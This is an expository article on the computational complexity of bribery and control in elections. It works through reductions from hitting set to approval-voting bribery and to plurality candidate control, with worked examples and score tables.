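# The Complexity of Bribery in Voting: Proving NP-Hardness by Reduction from Hitting Set

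## Elections, bribery and the hitting set problem

A bribery problem asks whether someone who can change a limited number of votes in an election can make a chosen candidate win, or keep that candidate from winning. It belongs to computational social choice, a field on the border of computer science and economics. Researchers have proved bribery NP-hard for many voting rules, which means that no fast algorithm solves every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false. Some of these proofs start from the hitting set problem, which asks whether a limited number of elements can be chosen so that every set in a given family contains at least one of them. They convert each instance of that problem into an election in which the briber can succeed only by solving the instance.

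### Elections and voting rules

An election has candidates, voters who cast ballots, and a rule that determines the winner or winners. Under most rules, a ballot ranks all the candidates from best to worst, without ties. Suppose three of five voters rank the candidates in the order x, y, z and the other two rank them in the order y, z, x.

*Plurality* counts only first places, so x wins by three votes to two. It is the simplest of the *scoring rules*. A scoring rule for m candidates is a list of whole numbers α₁ ≥ α₂ ≥ … ≥ αₘ ≥ 0. A candidate earns α₁ points for every ballot with their name in first place, α₂ for every second place and so on, and the highest total wins. Plurality is the list (1, 0, …, 0). Under *k-approval* each of the top k places earns one point. Under the *Borda* rule the last place earns nothing and each higher place earns one point more than the place below it. The five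 ballots give different winners under different rules:

| Rule | Points per place | x | y | z | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 1, 0, 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 | x |
| 2-approval | 1, 1, 0 | 3 | 5 | 2 | y |
| Borda | 2, 1, 0 | 6 | 7 | 2 | y |

Nobody ranks y last, which is worth nothing under plurality and a good deal under the other two rules.

In *approval voting*, each voter approves any number of candidates, and the candidate with the most approvals wins. If three voters approve x and y and two approve y alone, y wins by five to three. An approval ballot is therefore a set of candidates of any size, which makes the rule convenient for proofs that encode a family of sets in an election.

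### The bribery problem

*How Hard Is Bribery in Elections?* (Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra, 2006; journal version 2009) began the study of bribery as a computational problem. For any election rule, the input is a set of candidates, the voters' ballots, a distinguished candidate P\* whom the briber supports, and a whole number K, the budget. The problem is to decide whether changing the ballots of at most K voters can make P\* a winner. From here on, P denotes the main rival of P\*.

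A bribed voter casts whatever ballot the briber dictates, however different from the original, and the other voters do not react. Faliszewski and colleagues use "bribe" without moral judgement to mean a payment in their model. The same mathematics has innocent uses. *How to Tamper with a Parliament* (Bredereck, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues, 2026), a study of elections that distribute parliamentary seats, mentions a party deciding which voters its campaign should try to persuade. It also notes that requesting an audit after an election may be reasonable if very few changed votes would have given a party another seat.

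In the basic problem, every voter costs one unit to bribe, so K limits the number of voters bribed. In the *priced* variant, each voter has an individual price and K limits the total spent. In the *weighted* variant, some votes count for more than others, as shareholders' votes do. A problem with both prices and weights can be much harder than a problem with either alone. A proof that the basic problem is hard also applies to the more elaborate variants. For example, the basic problem is the priced problem with every price set to one, so an algorithm for the priced problem would also solve the basic one. A hardness proof is therefore most useful when it uses voters without prices or weights.

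The bribery described so far is *constructive*, meaning that the briber wants the distinguished candidate to win. In *destructive* bribery, the briber wants the distinguished candidate not to win and does not care who does. Under plurality with the five ballots above, one bribe is enough either to make y win or to stop x from winning, because if one supporter of x switches to y, then y wins by three votes to two.

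Under the *co-winner convention*, a candidate who ties for first place counts as a winner; under the unique-winner convention, a candidate must finish first alone. If x leads y by four votes to two, bribing one of x's voters to support y ties them at three each, which is enough for a briber backing y only under the co-winner convention. In destructive bribery, where the briber wants to stop x from winning, the same tie is enough only under the unique-winner convention. Faliszewski and colleagues use the co-winner convention by default and report that most of their proofs also work for unique winners after small changes, such as replacing a weak inequality with a strict one or adding a voter who already supports P\*.

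The model also assumes that the briber sees every ballot before choosing whom to pay. *The Complexity of Online Bribery in Sequential Elections* (2019) studies elections in which people vote one after another and the briber needs a plan that works whatever the unbribed voters do. Bribery under approval voting is NP-complete in the standard model but solvable in polynomial time in this sequential one. Because the briber doesn't yet know how later voters will vote, those voters differ at most in price or weight, which removes much of the difficulty of choosing among them.

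### Manipulation and control

Two older lines of research study other ways of tampering with an election. In *manipulation*, the dishonest voters are fixed in advance and look for ballots that will produce the result they want. In *control*, every voter is honest, but the organiser, called the chair, adds or removes candidates or voters, or splits the election into preliminary rounds. Bribery resembles both, since the briber chooses which voters to influence, as a chair might, and then chooses their ballots, as manipulators do.

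Approval voting shows how much the three can differ in difficulty. Manipulation is easy under this rule because, as *A Richer Understanding of the Complexity of Election Systems* notes, the manipulators all approve only the candidate they want. A bribed voter should cast the same ballot, yet Faliszewski and colleagues proved that bribery under approval voting is NP-complete. The difficulty must therefore lie entirely in choosing which voters to bribe, since the briber already knows how they should vote.

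Control under the same rule depends on the chair's powers. Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe (2005), in *Anyone but Him*, showed that a chair who can only add candidates can never make a candidate the unique winner if they aren't already, because new candidates don't change the existing candidates' totals. A chair who can add voters may well succeed, but deciding whether this is possible is NP-complete. The paper mainly studies destructive control, for which a polynomial-time algorithm finds the voters to add whenever adding voters can work.

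They also found that the rule for handling ties can change a problem's complexity. Suppose the chair of a plurality election wants a particular candidate to win and can divide the voters into two groups, whose preliminary votes decide who reaches the final. The chair's problem is solvable in polynomial time if candidates who tie for first in a preliminary vote are all eliminated, but NP-complete if they all advance. The tie rule matters much less in bribery, perhaps because bribery has no preliminary rounds.

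### P, NP and the direction of a reduction

The obvious way to solve a bribery problem is to try every possible group of voters. With 100 voters and a budget of 20 bribes, there are more than 5 × 10²⁰ groups, which is too many to check even though the electorate is small. Complexity theory studies whether a fundamentally faster method exists. An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if the number of steps it takes is at most a constant times some fixed power of the input length, such as its square or cube. *P* is the class of yes-or-no problems that polynomial-time algorithms can solve, and "easy" in this literature means in P.

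*NP* is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every yes answer has a short proof that one can check in polynomial time, though finding the proof may be hard. Most bribery problems are in NP because a list of the bribed voters and their new ballots proves that a successful bribery exists. To check the list, one adds up the cost, compares it with the budget and recounts the votes.

The word "most" is necessary because the last step assumes that counting the votes is easy. Under the rule that Charles Dodgson (Lewis Carroll) proposed in 1876, the winner is whoever needs the fewest swaps of neighbouring names on ballots to beat every other candidate head to head. Even without bribery, deciding whether a given candidate has won under this rule is NP-hard. Hemaspaandra and colleagues name the rules of Kemeny and Young as further examples. Winners are easy to find under plurality, approval voting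 and the scoring rules.

Theorists compare problems using *reductions*. The relevant kind here is the many-one reduction, and Faliszewski and colleagues give its standard definition. A problem A reduces to a problem B if there is a function f, computable in polynomial time, such that x is a yes-instance of A if and only if f(x) is a yes-instance of B. An instance is one concrete input, such as a particular election with a particular budget. The function converts each instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer, without having to find that answer.

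A problem is *NP-hard* if every problem in NP reduces to it, and *NP-complete* if it is also in NP. Stephen Cook showed in 1971 that NP-complete problems exist by proving that satisfiability is one. Satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a logical formula's variables makes the formula true. In *Reducibility among Combinatorial Problems*, Karp (1972) used chains of reductions from satisfiability to show that many classic problems about covering, packing, routing and scheduling are also NP-complete. He concluded that either all of these problems have polynomial-time algorithms or none does, and it is still not known which is true.

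Thanks to this work, proving that bribery is NP-hard doesn't require reducing every problem in NP to it. One reduction from a problem already known to be NP-hard is enough, because reductions can be chained. The reduction must go *from* the known hard problem *to* bribery. If hitting set reduces to bribery, a fast algorithm for bribery would also give a fast algorithm for hitting set, which would translate the instance into an election, run the bribery algorithm and report its answer. Since hitting set is NP-hard, every problem in NP would then have a fast algorithm.

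A reduction in the other direction, from bribery to hitting set, would show only that a solver for hitting set can also solve bribery, which is true of easy problems too. For example, bribery under plurality with plain voters is in P, so a reduction can simply solve the bribery instance and output a fixed hitting set instance with the same answer. Beginners often get the direction wrong, perhaps because in everyday speech one "reduces" a hard task to an easier one.

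NP-hardness rules out polynomial-time algorithms unless P = NP, but it does not imply that the running time must grow exponentially with the number of elements or voters. A result about a problem related to hitting set illustrates this difference.

### Hitting set

An instance of hitting set consists of r elements, a family of q nonempty sets of these elements, and a whole number K. The question is whether some choice of at most K elements contains at least one member of every set. Such a choice is a *hitting set*. Bredereck and colleagues state the problem in this form and require K to be no larger than either r or q. This excludes only instances whose answer is obviously yes, since one can take every element when K is at least r, and one element from each set when K is at least q.

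The example used throughout has four elements a, b, c, d and four sets:

S1 = {a, b}, S2 = {a, c}, S3 = {a, d}, S4 = {b, c}.

With K = 2 the answer is yes. Element a lies in S1, S2 and S3, and b and c both lie in S4, so {a, b} and {a, c} are hitting sets. No other pair works, because {a, d} misses S4, and a hitting set without a needs all three of b, c and d to hit S1, S2 and S3. With K = 1 the answer is no, because a misses S4, b and c miss S3, and d misses S1.

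The usual reference for the hardness of hitting set is Karp's 1972 paper, which Bredereck and colleagues cite. But Karp used the name for a different problem, as Chen, Jiang and Zhu (2026) point out in *Subexponential-Time Exact-One Hitting Set*. His version asks for a choice that contains *exactly* one element of every set, with no limit on the number of elements chosen. In the example, no such choice exists, whatever the budget. If a is chosen, then S1 and S2 rule out b and c, and S4 is not hit. If a is not chosen, then S1 and S2 require both b and c, and S4 is hit twice. *Control Complexity in Fallback Voting* (2010) uses the version with at most K elements and credits it to Garey and Johnson's 1979 textbook.

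Karp's version, the related problem mentioned above, is NP-complete. Chen and colleagues nevertheless solve it in time 2^o(r), where r is the number of elements, times a factor polynomial in the input length. This is less than exponential in r but still far more than polynomial. Their algorithm relies on a theorem about counting the solutions of logical formulas that OpenAI published in 2026.

Karp's version requires exactly one element from each set, so two members of the same set can never appear together. *Standard Quadratic Formulations of Many NP Problems* (2026) notes that the version with a budget has no such conflicts between pairs; it requires the chosen elements to cover all the sets collectively. This requirement suits elections well. If a briber needs a rival to lose one vote, a loss of two also works, so "at least one" is natural to express in vote totals, while "exactly one"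 is not.

The hardness of the budgeted version does not depend on the citation, because the problem contains *vertex cover*, which is on Karp's list. A graph is a collection of points, some pairs of which are joined by lines, and vertex cover is the problem of deciding whether K points suffice to touch every line. This is the special case of hitting set in which every set has exactly two elements, with the points as elements and the lines as sets. A general problem is at least as hard as any of its special cases, so the budgeted version is hard too. Skiena calls this style of proof "restriction" in *The NP-Completeness Challenge*, lecture notes that include the hardness of hitting set as an exercise.

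The running example is such a case. Its graph is a triangle on a, b and c with a fourth point d attached to a. No single point lies on all three sides of the triangle, which again shows that K = 1 fails. Vertex cover is NP-complete even for graphs in which every point has exactly three neighbours, so hitting set remains hard under that restriction.

*Set cover*, another problem on Karp's list, asks whether K sets from a given family together contain every element. It is hitting set with elements and sets exchanged. As *Oscillator Formulations of Many NP Problems* (2025) explains, each old set becomes a new element, and each old element becomes the set of all the old sets that contained it. In the example, a becomes {S1, S2, S3}, b becomes {S1, S4}, c becomes {S2, S4} and d becomes {S3}. Before the exchange, a and b hit every set. After it, the sets that come from a and b cover S1, S2, S3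 and S4. Reductions from set cover and from hitting set therefore rely on the hardness of the same underlying problem. Faliszewski and colleagues, however, mostly reduced from two other problems, exact cover by 3-sets and Partition.

### What a reduction has to prove

A reduction from hitting set to a bribery problem converts any family of sets and any number K, in polynomial time, into an election with a distinguished candidate and a budget, which is usually also K. Elements become things the briber can pay for, and sets become conditions that must hold for the briber to get the desired result. The proof must then show that a hitting set of size at most K yields a successful bribery within the budget, and that any such bribery yields a hitting set of size at most K.

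One direction of the proof, usually short, shows that a hitting set yields a successful bribery. Given K elements that hit every set, the author names the corresponding bribes and adds up the votes. In the example with K = 2, it would be enough to say which two bribes stand for a and b and check that they achieve the briber's aim.

The proof must also show that a successful bribery yields a hitting set, and this takes most of the work. The briber may spend the budget on anything the rules allow, including voters added only to adjust the totals and ballots that correspond to no element. In the example with K = 1, there is no hitting set, so the author must show that every possible single bribe fails, including those the construction did not intend. The definition of bribery does not forbid unintended bribes, so the author can guard against them only by choosing vote totals that make each one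 either fall short or do no more than some choice of K elements would.

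## A first reduction: from hitting set to bribery under approval voting

Bribery under approval voting is hard only because the briber must choose whom to bribe. Faliszewski and colleagues proved that this choice is NP-hard with a short reduction from exact cover by 3-sets. With a few changes, their proof becomes a reduction from hitting set.

### The original proof from exact cover

An instance of *exact cover by 3-sets* consists of 3t elements and m sets, each containing three of these elements. The question is whether some t of the sets together contain every element. The cover is called "exact" because t sets of three can contain all 3t elements only if no two of them overlap.

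The reduction turns each element into a rival of P\* and sets the budget to t. The election has three kinds of voters:

- For each set, one voter approves exactly the three rivals who stand for its members.
- For each rival, padding voters who approve that rival alone bring the rival's total up to m + 1. An element that lies in ℓ of the sets needs m − ℓ + 1 of them.
- Another m − t voters approve only P\*.

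P\* therefore starts with m − t approvals and every rival with m + 1. If an exact cover exists, the briber pays the t voters who represent its sets to approve only P\*. P\* then rises to m approvals, each rival loses exactly one and falls to m, and P\* wins under the co-winner convention because all candidates tie for first place.

Now suppose that bribing at most t voters succeeds. The bribes raise P\* to at most m approvals, so each of the 3t rivals must lose at least one. The briber must therefore remove an average of at least three approvals per bribe. A padding voter approves only one rival, so every bribe must go to a voter who represents a set. No two of these voters can approve the same rival, so their sets form an exact cover.

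In an example with six elements, numbered 1 to 6, and the sets {1, 2, 3}, {3, 4, 5} and {4, 5, 6}, m = 3 and t = 2, so P\* starts with 1 approval and each rival with 4. Bribing the voters for {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6} leaves all seven candidates with 3. Bribing the voters for {1, 2, 3} and {3, 4, 5} takes two approvals from rival 3 and none from rival 6, who keeps 4 and beats P\*.

The counting argument works because every set has three members. In a hitting set instance, one element may lie in many sets and another in only one, so the number of approvals a bribery removes is little help in identifying the voters the briber paid. The hitting set version keeps the layout of the election but must handle padding voters differently.

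### The same construction with hitting set as the source

The hitting set version adapts the published proof, which uses only exact cover. In that proof, the elements to be covered become rivals and the sets that cover them become voters. In hitting set, the elements hit the sets, so the sets become the rivals and the elements become the voters.

Take an instance with r elements, sets S1, …, Sq and a number K no larger than r. The candidates are P\* and one rival for each set, with Rj standing for Sj. Choose a whole number T, which will be the starting total of every rival. The voters are:

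- *Element voters.* For each element, one voter approves exactly the rivals whose sets contain that element.
- *Padding voters.* For each rival, enough voters approve that rival alone to bring the rival's total to T.
- *Supporters.* T − 1 − K voters approve only P\*.

The budget is K, and all voters cost the same and count equally.

T must be at least K + 1, because the number of supporters cannot be negative. It must also be at least the size of the largest set, because the element voters who approve Rj are exactly the members of Sj, and padding voters can raise a rival's total but not lower it. The smallest T that meets both conditions is at most r + 1, and with this T the election has fewer than (q + 2)(r + 1) voters. The number of voters must be polynomial because the reduction has to write out every ballot in polynomial time.

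For the running example with K = 2, T could be as low as 3. Setting T = 4 gives P\* a supporter to start with:

| Voters | How many | Whom they approve |
|---|---|---|
| Element a | 1 | R1, R2, R3 |
| Element b | 1 | R1, R4 |
| Element c | 1 | R2, R4 |
| Element d | 1 | R3 |
| Padding | 2 for each rival | that rival only |
| Supporters | 1 | P\* only |

Every set has two members, so each rival gets two approvals from element voters and two from padding voters. There are 13 voters in all. Each rival starts with 4 approvals, and P\* starts with 1.

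### A hitting set gives a successful bribery

Suppose some choice of at most K elements hits every set. If it has fewer than K elements, we add others until it has exactly K, which is possible because K ≤ r. The enlarged choice still hits every set. Hemaspaandra and colleagues take the same step in their hitting set reductions for control. It is necessary here because P\* needs all K extra approvals to win.

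The briber pays the K corresponding element voters to approve only P\*, which raises P\* from T − 1 − K approvals to T − 1. Each set contains a chosen element, so each rival loses at least one approval and ends with at most T − 1. P\* therefore wins outright or ties for first place.

In the example, the pairs of elements that include a, together with the pair b and c, give these results:

| Bribed voters | P\* | R1 | R2 | R3 | R4 | Does P\* win? |
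|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | No |
| a and b | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | Yes |
| a and c | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | Yes |
| a and d | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 | No |
| b and c | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | No |

The pair {a, d} misses S4, so R4 keeps all four approvals. Likewise, {b, c} misses S3, so R3 keeps all four of its approvals. If the briber pays a and b, R1 loses two approvals, one more than necessary, which does no harm.

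### A successful bribery gives a hitting set

Some successful briberies include padding voters. If the briber pays the voter for a and one of R4's padding voters, P\* and all four rivals finish with 3 approvals, so P\* is a winner. The padding voter does not represent an element, so the two bribed voters do not directly give a hitting set.

Take any bribery of at most K voters that makes P\* a winner, whatever ballots the bribed voters now cast. Each bribe adds at most one approval to P\*, who therefore finishes with at most T − 1. Every rival started with T, so every rival must have lost at least one. A rival loses an approval only when the briber pays someone who used to approve that rival. Now turn the bribed voters into elements:

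- For a bribed element voter, take that voter's element.
- For a bribed padding voter who approved Rj, take any element of Sj.
- For a bribed supporter of P\*, take nothing.

This gives at most K elements. To show that they hit a given set Sj, we consider a bribed voter who used to approve Rj. If this was an element voter, its element belongs to Sj, because an element voter approves Rj only if its element is in Sj. If it was a padding voter, the element taken in exchange also belongs to Sj. The chosen elements therefore hit every set, which completes the proof of NP-hardness. Approval bribery is also in NP, so it is NP-complete.

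The exchange works because bribing one of Rj's padding voters lowers only Rj's score. Bribing the voter for any element of Sj also lowers Rj's score, and may lower other rivals' scores too, so it is always at least as useful. In the bribery that used one of R4's padding voters, replacing that voter with the voter for b or c gives {a, b} or {a, c}, both of which are hitting sets.

With K = 1 the example has no hitting set, so the construction should produce an election that one bribe cannot win. We keep T = 4, so P\* now has T − 1 − K = 2 supporters, and there are 14 voters. One bribe takes P\* to at most 3 approvals, so all four rivals must lose an approval for P\* to win. No voter approves more than three of them, so one bribe is not enough. Even bribing the voter for a leaves R4 with 4 approvals, and bribing a padding voter leaves three rivals with 4.

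The problem is hard partly because each bribe removes a whole bundle of approvals, and these bundles overlap. If the briber paid for each approval separately, the problem would be in P. An equally important reason is that the briber must lower *every* rival. Destructive bribery is easy under this rule because only one rival needs to overtake the distinguished candidate.

### Why padding voters must approve only one rival

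Letting each padding voter approve several rivals would require fewer voters, but it can break the reduction. In the example with K = 1, two voters who approve all four rivals would bring the totals to 4, just as eight voters who approve one rival each do. But the briber can then pay one of the two voters, which lowers all four rivals to 3 and raises P\* to 3. P\* wins although no single element hits every set, so the reduction gives the wrong answer. The two elections have the same starting scores and differ only in how the approvals are distributed among ballots, so checking the totals is not enough to verify a proof of this kind.

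A padding voter who approves only Rj is in effect the voter for an extra element that belongs to Sj and to no other set. The example already has such an element, d, whose voter approves only R3, just as R3's padding voters do. Adding such private elements to a set never changes the size of the smallest hitting set, because any original member of the set can replace a private one. In *Anyone but Him*, Hemaspaandra and colleagues needed hitting set instances with many elements relative to the number of sets, so they added K + 1 private elements to every set and noted that the answer stays the same.

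Their proof for control by deleting voters under approval voting protects the padding voters differently, by having each one approve the favoured candidate along with some of the rivals. The favoured candidate loses an approval if such a voter is deleted, so the chair has no reason to do it, and one padding voter can add an approval to many rivals at once.

The same idea only partly carries over to bribery. In the example with K = 1, two padding voters who approve all four rivals and P\* work. They bring each rival to 4 approvals and P\* to 2, and P\* needs no other supporters. Bribing one of them lowers the rivals to 3 but leaves P\* at 2. With K = 2, P\* must start three approvals behind each rival. Voters who approve both P\* and a rival do not change this gap, and the element voters supply only two of the three approvals, so each rival needs at least one padding voter who does not approve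 P\*. Padding voters who each approve a single rival are more numerous, but they work for sets of any size.

Rules with less flexible ballots make padding harder. Under 3-approval each voter must approve exactly three candidates, so a padding voter cannot approve only one rival. *The Complexity of Manipulating k-Approval Elections* (2010) gives a reduction from exact cover for this rule, with the same scores as in the approval voting proof: m − t for the favoured candidate, m + 1 for each rival and a budget of t. Each padding voter approves two rivals and a "buffer" candidate whom nobody else approves. Bribing a voter who stands for a set removes three approvals from the rivals, while bribing any other voter removes at most two. The briber must remove 3t approvals with t bribes and so cannot bribe any padding voters.

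The exchange argument would fail after that change. If a padding voter in the running example approved both R3 and R4, no single element could replace the bribe, because S3 = {a, d} and S4 = {b, c} share no member. Exact cover suits 3-approval better, since its counting argument still works when padding voters approve two rivals.

A hardness proof for ordinary bribery cannot simply declare the padding voters unbribable, because this can change the problem. Hemaspaandra and Schnoor (2018) give an example in *Complexity Dichotomies for Unweighted Scoring Rules*. Under a rule that takes two points from the candidate in last place on a ballot and one point from the candidate just above, bribery is in P, but it becomes NP-complete if the input may mark some voters as unbribable.

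Padding voters must instead be unattractive to the briber. Hemaspaandra and Schnoor call them "setup votes" and describe designing them as the main technical difficulty of their bribery proofs. For the related problem of deleting voters, one of their constructions uses a chain of dummy candidates who start level with the favoured candidate. Deleting one padding vote lets the first dummy pull ahead. Pulling that dummy back takes further deletions, which push the next dummy ahead, and so on until the deletions exceed the budget. Proofs for approval voting don't need such constructions because a ballot may name as few as one candidate.

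### The score gap and the budget

The number of supporters, T − 1 − K, is chosen so that the briber must hit every set. The difference between Rj's total and P\*'s starts at K + 1 and must fall to zero or below. A bribe lowers it by two if the voter approved Rj and not P\*, since Rj loses an approval and P\* gains one. Any other bribe lowers it by at most one. If all K bribes were of the other kind, the difference would still be at least one, and Rj would beat P\*. At least one bribed voter must therefore have approved Rj, and the same holds for every rival.

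Moving the starting score of P\* by one vote in either direction ruins the proof:

| P\* starts at | P\* after K useful bribes | Approvals each rival must lose | What fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| T − K | T | None | A successful bribery need not give a hitting set |
| T − 1 − K | T − 1 | At least one | Nothing |
| T − 2 − K | T − 2 | At least two | A hitting set need not give a successful bribery |

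If P\* had one extra supporter, bribing any K element voters would make P\* a winner, because P\* would reach T and tie with the rivals who had lost no approvals. In the example with K = 1 and T = 4, P\* would start at 3. Bribing the voter for d would leave P\*, R1, R2 and R4 at 4 and R3 at 3. P\* would be a winner even though d misses three of the four sets, so the reduction would map a no-instance of hitting set to a yes-instance of bribery.

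If P\* had one supporter fewer, bribing the voters that correspond to a hitting set might not be enough. In the example with K = 2 and T = 4, P\* would start at 0. Bribing a and b would bring P\* to 2, while R2, R3 and R4 would still have 3. No other pair of bribes would succeed either, because all four rivals would have to fall from 4 to 2. That requires removing eight approvals, and bribing two voters can remove at most five. The reduction would therefore map a yes-instance to a no-instance. The other direction of the proof would still hold, because if every rival has lost two approvals, then every rival has lost at least one, and the exchange still produces a hitting set.

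An error of one vote can be easy to miss. In the example with K = 2, starting P\* at T − K still gives the right answer, since a hitting set exists and the election is winnable. The mistake shows up only on an instance without a hitting set, so it is worth testing a construction on a no-instance as well as a yes-instance.

### The unique-winner version

If P\* must be the sole winner, the tie that ends the proof above is no longer enough. Adding one voter who approves only P\* fixes the reduction. P\* then starts at T − K, which was too high under the co-winner convention, and reaches at most T. A rival who keeps all T approvals would at least tie with P\*, so every rival must again lose at least one.

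Both halves of the proof then work as before. Given a hitting set of K elements, P\* ends with T approvals and every rival with at most T − 1. Given a successful bribery, exchanging padding voters for elements produces a hitting set. In the example with K = 2, P\* starts at 2. Bribing a and b gives P\* 4 approvals and its rivals 2, 3, 3 and 3, so P\* wins outright, while bribing a and d leaves P\* and R4 tied at 4.

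### A related proof without a budget

Vote totals can fix the number of chosen elements even when the problem sets no limit on how many voters may be deleted. In *Approximating Electoral Control Problems*, Bui, Chavrimootoo and colleagues (2025) studied a chair who may delete any number of voters so that a candidate p beats every other candidate head to head. They reduced hitting set to this problem, again with one candidate for each set and one voter for each element. Here the element voters who *remain* form the hitting set.

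The election also has K + 1 special voters, a candidate e, and K + 1 further candidates dᵢ, one for each special voter. The chair cannot delete any special voter. If the chair deletes the voter paired with dᵢ, every remaining voter ranks exactly one of dᵢ and e above p, so p cannot have a majority against both. The special voters all prefer p to e, and every element voter prefers e to p, so at most K element voters can stay. Each dᵢ leads p by K − 1 votes among the special voters, and every element voter prefers p to dᵢ, so at least K element voters must stay. The chair must therefore keep exactly K element voters.

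This reduction encodes the sets much as the one for approval voting did. Among the special voters, p leads each set's candidate by K − 1 votes. If all K remaining element voters preferred that candidate, p would lose by one vote, so at least one of them must prefer p. By construction, an element voter prefers p to a set's candidate exactly when the voter's element belongs to that set. In the running example with K = 2, there are three special voters and four element voters. If the chair keeps the voters for a and b, p beats the candidate for S4 by three votes to two. If the chair keeps those for a and d, p loses to that candidate by three votes to two.

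## Hitting set in election control: adding candidates under plurality

Hitting set appears in the study of election tampering well before bribery does. *How Hard Is It to Control an Election?* (Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick, 1992) began the study of control, in which a chair tries to make a chosen candidate the unique winner. It compares plurality with Condorcet voting, under which a candidate wins only by beating every other candidate head to head. Control by adding or deleting voters is easy under plurality but NP-complete under Condorcet voting. Control by adding, deleting or dividing candidates is NP-complete under plurality. Under Condorcet voting, adding candidates never helps the chair, and control by deleting or dividing them is easy.

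Under plurality, a new candidate can change the result without coming close to winning, by taking first-place votes from existing candidates. Under Condorcet and approval voting, a new candidate doesn't change how any two existing candidates compare, so a chair who wants to stop a candidate from winning only needs to check whether some new candidate would beat or tie that candidate. Under plurality, the chair may need to add several new candidates, and their effects overlap because two who appeal to the same voters can take those votes only once. A briber can produce a similar effect in a parliamentary election by getting a small party over the threshold for seats.

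*The Complexity of Manipulating k-Approval Elections* outlines the 1992 proof for adding candidates under plurality, which is a reduction from hitting set. The potential new candidates represent the elements. The election starts with the chair's favourite, a main rival and a third candidate. Adding new candidates helps the favourite catch the main rival but also helps the third candidate catch the favourite, so the chair can add only a limited number.

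Hemaspaandra and colleagues studied the destructive problems in a paper whose journal version appeared in 2007. They also used the unique-winner convention. They reduce from hitting set in all their hardness proofs for plurality and from exact cover by 3-sets in all those for approval voting. The plurality proofs share a single election, Construction 4.28 in the paper.

### The election

The paper calls its two main candidates c and w, but they are P and P\* here because c is already an element in the running example. P is the candidate the chair wants to stop, and P\* is the only one who can overtake P. Each of the r elements also has one candidate who may be added. Every voter ranks all the candidates, and each vote counts for the highest-ranked one who is standing.

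| Start of the ballot | Number of voters | In the example, K = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| P, then P\* | 2(r − K) + 2q(K + 1) + 4 | 32 |
| P\*, then P | 2q(K + 1) + 5 | 29 |
| The members of one set, then P | 2(K + 1) for each set | 6 for each set |
| One element, then P\* | 2 for each element | 2 for each element |

The example has 93 voters. If only P and P\* stand, P gets 56 votes, from the first block and all the set voters, and P\* gets the other 37.

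A set's voters stop voting for P once any member of the set runs, so adding a second member takes no more of their votes from P. Plurality voting therefore directly captures the requirement that at least one member of the set be chosen. In the reduction to approval bribery, a rival instead lost one approval for every chosen member of the set.

Each added candidate also takes two votes from P\*, because two voters rank that candidate first and P\* second. Since a belongs to three sets, adding it takes 18 votes from P and two from P\*. Adding b as well takes the six voters of S4 from P and another two from P\*. P then has only the votes of the first block, which no added candidate can take, so a third added candidate would take votes only from P\*.

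| Added | Sets missed | P | P\* | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | All four | 56 | 37 | P |
| a | S4 | 38 | 35 | P |
| a and b | None | 32 | 33 | P\* |
| a and c | None | 32 | 33 | P\* |
| a and d | S4 | 38 | 33 | P |
| a, b and c | None | 32 | 31 | P |
| All four | None | 32 | 29 | P |

The chair may add any number of the available candidates. K affects only the sizes of the voter blocks, yet adding three candidates fails even when they hit every set.

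### Why only a small hitting set works

Suppose the chair adds x candidates who together miss ℓ of the sets. Then P gets 2(r − K) + 2q(K + 1) + 4 + 2(K + 1)ℓ votes, and P\* gets 2q(K + 1) + 5 + 2(r − x). Subtracting the first from the second gives the lead of P\* over P:

1 + 2(K − x) − 2(K + 1)ℓ.

P\* beats P exactly when x + (K + 1)ℓ is at most K. Each missed set adds K + 1 to this sum, so P\* beats P only if the newcomers hit every set and there are at most K of them. Conversely, if there is a hitting set of at most K elements, the chair can add the corresponding candidates to make P\* win.

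The proof must also rule out a win by one of the newcomers. Even a newcomer who received every set voter's vote would have at most 2q(K + 1) + 2 votes, counting the two voters for the newcomer's element. P always has at least 2q(K + 1) + 4 votes from the first block. In the example, any newcomer has at most 26 votes and P has at least 32.

For K = 1, where the example has no hitting set, the first two blocks shrink to 26 and 21 voters, and each set has four voters. Adding a alone leaves P ahead by 30 votes to 27. Adding a and b hits every set but still leaves P ahead by 26 to 25, which is the closest the chair can get to winning.

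The set blocks are larger than this problem requires. If each set had two voters instead of 2(K + 1), and the first two blocks were reduced to match, P\* would overtake P exactly when x + ℓ is at most K. In the example with K = 2, adding a alone would then let P\* beat P by 19 votes to 18, although a misses S4. The reduction would still give the right answer, because adding a member of each missed set gives a hitting set of at most x + ℓ elements. The same kind of exchange dealt with bribed padding voters under approval voting. Hemaspaandra and colleagues' larger blocks make the exchange unnecessary, since the added candidates are themselves a hitting set.

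P and P\* never tie, because the 5 in the second block is the only odd term in their two scores, so P always has an even number of votes and P\* an odd number. The reduction therefore works whether the chair must push P out of first place altogether or only bring about a tie. It also proves the constructive problem hard, because P never loses first place to anyone but P\*. If the problem limits the number of additions, the reduction still works with the limit set to K.

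### Deleting and dividing the candidates

The argument about scores applies to any group of candidates that includes P, however the chair formed it. If P\* is missing from the group, the voters in the second block vote for P, who wins easily. P therefore fails to win only when the other candidates are P\* and a hitting set of at most K elements. Hemaspaandra and colleagues use this fact for several kinds of control.

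For *deleting candidates*, all candidates stand at first, and the chair may remove up to r − K candidates other than P. In the example, P leads P\* by 32 votes to 29, and the chair may remove two candidates. Removing c and d returns four votes to P\*, two for each, and leaves P's total unchanged, so P\* wins by 33 to 32. The remaining elements form the hitting set.

Bui and colleagues adapted this proof to the case where the chair may delete any number of candidates. They concluded that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the smallest number of deletions that will stop a candidate from winning.

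The constructive version of deletion needs a different election, because a chair who wants P\* to win could delete P. *The Complexity of Manipulating k-Approval Elections* makes one more copy of each rival than the number of candidates the chair may delete, so at least one copy of every rival survives.

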